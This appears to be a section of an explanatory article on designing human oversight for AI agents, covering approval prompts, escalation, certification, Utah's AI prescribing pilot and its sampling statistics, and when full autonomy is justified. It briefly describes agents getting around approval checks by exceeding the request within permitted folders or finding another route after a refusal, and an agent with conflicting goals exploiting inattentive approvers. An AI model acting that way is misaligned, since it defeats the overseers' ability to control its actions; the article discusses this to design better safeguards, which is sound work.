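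When a workflow includes a payment, a mistake in any earlier step can do permanent damage. If the payment is the last step and every failed run buys the wrong thing, 332 of 1,000 runs end in a wrong purchase. A final review finds 80% of these, but only after the money has gone. The same three-minute review just before the payment would stop about 266 of them and miss 66. The reviewer has to see the whole order, because a prompt that shows only the price and the shop would hide a wrong part number.

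Designers have to decide which actions need human approval. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a platform where agents help run scientific computing jobs, the agent can read logs and edit the user's project files without asking. It needs approval to write elsewhere in the user's home folder, where it could change the settings that restrict it. It also needs approval to submit a job, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

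The type of action is only a rough guide to the risk, because deleting a file is harmless if there is a good backup. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also considered the consequences and whether they could undo them, and the study suggests showing both in the approval prompt. It identifies two ways an agent can get around such a check. The agent may do more than the user asked while staying inside the folder it has permission to use, or it may look for another route after a refusal. A refusal therefore has to cover the outcome, because other commands may do the same thing as the blocked one.

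Users can also decide some of these cases in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) studies people without a software background who set one plain-language rule for each type of consequence. A rule that allows or forbids a whole category removes the prompts, but a rule to ask first still prompts the person every time.

### Waiting for the agent to ask

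Under escalation, the agent works alone until it is unsure, then asks the person. In the example, this takes about one question per run and gives the same 75% success as 20 inattentive approvals. But the person never sees the mistakes the agent is confident about. The example assumes the agent flags 30% of its errors, which may be generous given how seldom the agents in ProSoftArena and Magentic-UI asked for help. Separate programs can alert the person instead, but Alibaba's alerts for customer frustration often came too late.

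Feng and colleagues would call the person here an approver, a role they consider best for jobs with many low-stakes decisions. But the agent may not recognise which actions are consequential, and a person who is seldom involved may start approving without thought. An agent with goals that conflict with the user's could exploit this to get risky actions approved. For high-stakes work that demands expertise, Feng and colleagues favour the operator role, in which the person leads. They also see value in the operator and collaborator roles for people who need to practise a skill they are learning.

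Companies can use these roles to set rules for their agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five levels and calls for stricter controls as autonomy increases. Feng and colleagues propose certificates that would state the highest level at which an agent may operate. An outside body would test the agent before issuing a certificate, and the developer would have to renew it after changing the agent's tools or environment. The outside body would need evidence from real use or realistic tests, and a pilot in Utah shows how much can be required.

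### Utah's prescribing pilot

In October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI issues first prescriptions for acne. Patients must be adults, and the AI can choose only from preapproved topical treatments. It does not treat severe acne. The physician's part shrinks in three stages:

- For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient receives it.
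- Up to the 500th patient, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards.
- After that, a physician checks a sample.

Accounts of the Utah pilot differ on the number of physicians and the sampling schedule. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes one physician in the first stage and a weekly sample in the third. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), drawing on the company's blog post, describes two physicians in the first stage and a 10% sample each month in the third, plus a review of every case with an escalation or side effect. ABC News also reports that moving to the next stage requires 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

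Checking a sample takes little time because people don't check most of the work. For the same reason, it does little for individual patients. Its main use is to estimate the error rate so that someone can stop the system if the rate is too high. If a share q of prescriptions is wrong, the chance that n checks include at least one wrong one is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If n checks find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence.

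| Cases checked | Highest error rate consistent with finding none | Chance of finding an error that affects 1 in 100 | Chance of finding an error that affects 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 63% | 10% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 99% | 39% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | almost 100% | 95% |

(These figures assume that the physician recognises every error.)

If the first 500 patients have no serious problems, Utah can be fairly confident that such problems affect fewer than one patient in 100, but not fewer than one in 1,000. Showing the latter with similar confidence would take about 3,000 checks without a serious problem, and with a 10% sample the AI would have to issue 30,000 prescriptions first. If it issued 1,000 a month and one of them was seriously wrong, a monthly sample of 100 would include a bad one once every ten months, on average. Splitting the same sample into weekly batches could reveal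 a sudden fault sooner, but it would not find more errors.

Reviewing every side effect focuses the physician's time on cases that are more likely to have gone wrong. But a patient with the wrong diagnosis may have no side effect to report, and the physician would then see the case only by chance or if the patient asked for help.

The agreement threshold is also less strict than it looks. An AI that physicians agreed with 93% of the time in the long run would still have a 29% chance of reaching 95 out of the first 100. And disagreement does not always mean the AI is wrong. In an earlier Utah pilot, the company Doctronic used an AI to renew existing prescriptions. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals it recommended. A second physician reviewed the disputed cases, and in 97%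 of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. The system would therefore meet a 95% threshold only if the second review counted.

That pilot's staged approach drew objections. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that in April 2026 Utah's Medical Licensing Board urged the state to suspend the pilot. The consumer group Public Citizen, in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), warned that review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". The state replied, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), that the AI must pass complex or conflicting cases to a physician, and that patients and pharmacists can ask for one. The first safeguard is a form of escalation, so it depends on the AI recognising that a case is complex.

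### When full autonomy is the better choice

The case for removing the person is clearest when they introduce more errors than they correct. In the 20-step example, someone who catches 90% of errors does net harm if they wrongly override more than 1.8% of the agent's correct steps. If they catch only 30%, the limit is 0.6%. Feng and colleagues give the example of information so complex that a user who intervenes would introduce errors the agent would have avoided. The main objection is that such a comparison covers only the cases already tested. If the work changes, the agent may start making new mistakes with nobody there to notice them.

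Full autonomy also makes sense when mistakes do little harm. A three-minute review that rescues 27 runs in 100 is worthwhile only if a failed run would waste more than about 11 minutes beyond the time needed to repair it. If the agent succeeded in 99% of runs, that threshold would rise to more than six hours. But the person who skips the review may not be the one who suffers from the mistake, and an agent can repeat the same small mistake in thousands of runs. Utah addresses part of this problem through liability. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla Health from disclaiming responsibility for harm from the AI's output in its terms of service. This gives the company a reason to be careful, but any compensation reaches a patient only after the harm.

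Feng and colleagues also think full autonomy can be justified in a closed environment, such as a simulation, where the agent's actions can't affect the outside world. A person's approval adds little safety there. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such sandboxes as safe but demanding to maintain, because each new capability needs its own configuration. Some of the human effort therefore moves from approving actions to configuring the sandbox, where a mistake can let any of the agent's later actions affect the outside world.

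An automatic check can replace the person if it catches more. In Anthropic's test, the program blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while people blocked 13.6%. Anthropic also reports that, among business customers who adopted the automatic mode, its users submit about 25% more pull requests, though these users may differ in other ways and not all submitted code is useful. But the program checks only for danger, so an agent can pass every check and still build something the user didn't want. Evidence for removing the approvals therefore doesn't yet justify removing the final review.

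Volume is a weaker reason. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) reports that human approval isn't always advisable as companies start to deploy thousands of agents. Nobody can approve every action at that scale, but a company can check a random sample. About 3,000 checks are enough to detect an error that affects one task in 1,000, whether the agents complete 30,000 tasks or three million.
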